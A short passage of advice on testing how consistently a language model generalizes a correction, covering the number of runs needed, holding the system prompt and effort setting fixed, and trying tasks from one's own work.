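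Twenty runs are enough to detect only large differences, since a model that generalizes half the time could easily do so in anywhere from 6 to 14 of them. The system prompt should stay the same throughout, and so should the effort setting, except in a separate comparison of low and high effort. Testing a task from one's own work instead of the misspelt document is also useful, because a model that corrects a name throughout a page may still leave the login form unchanged.
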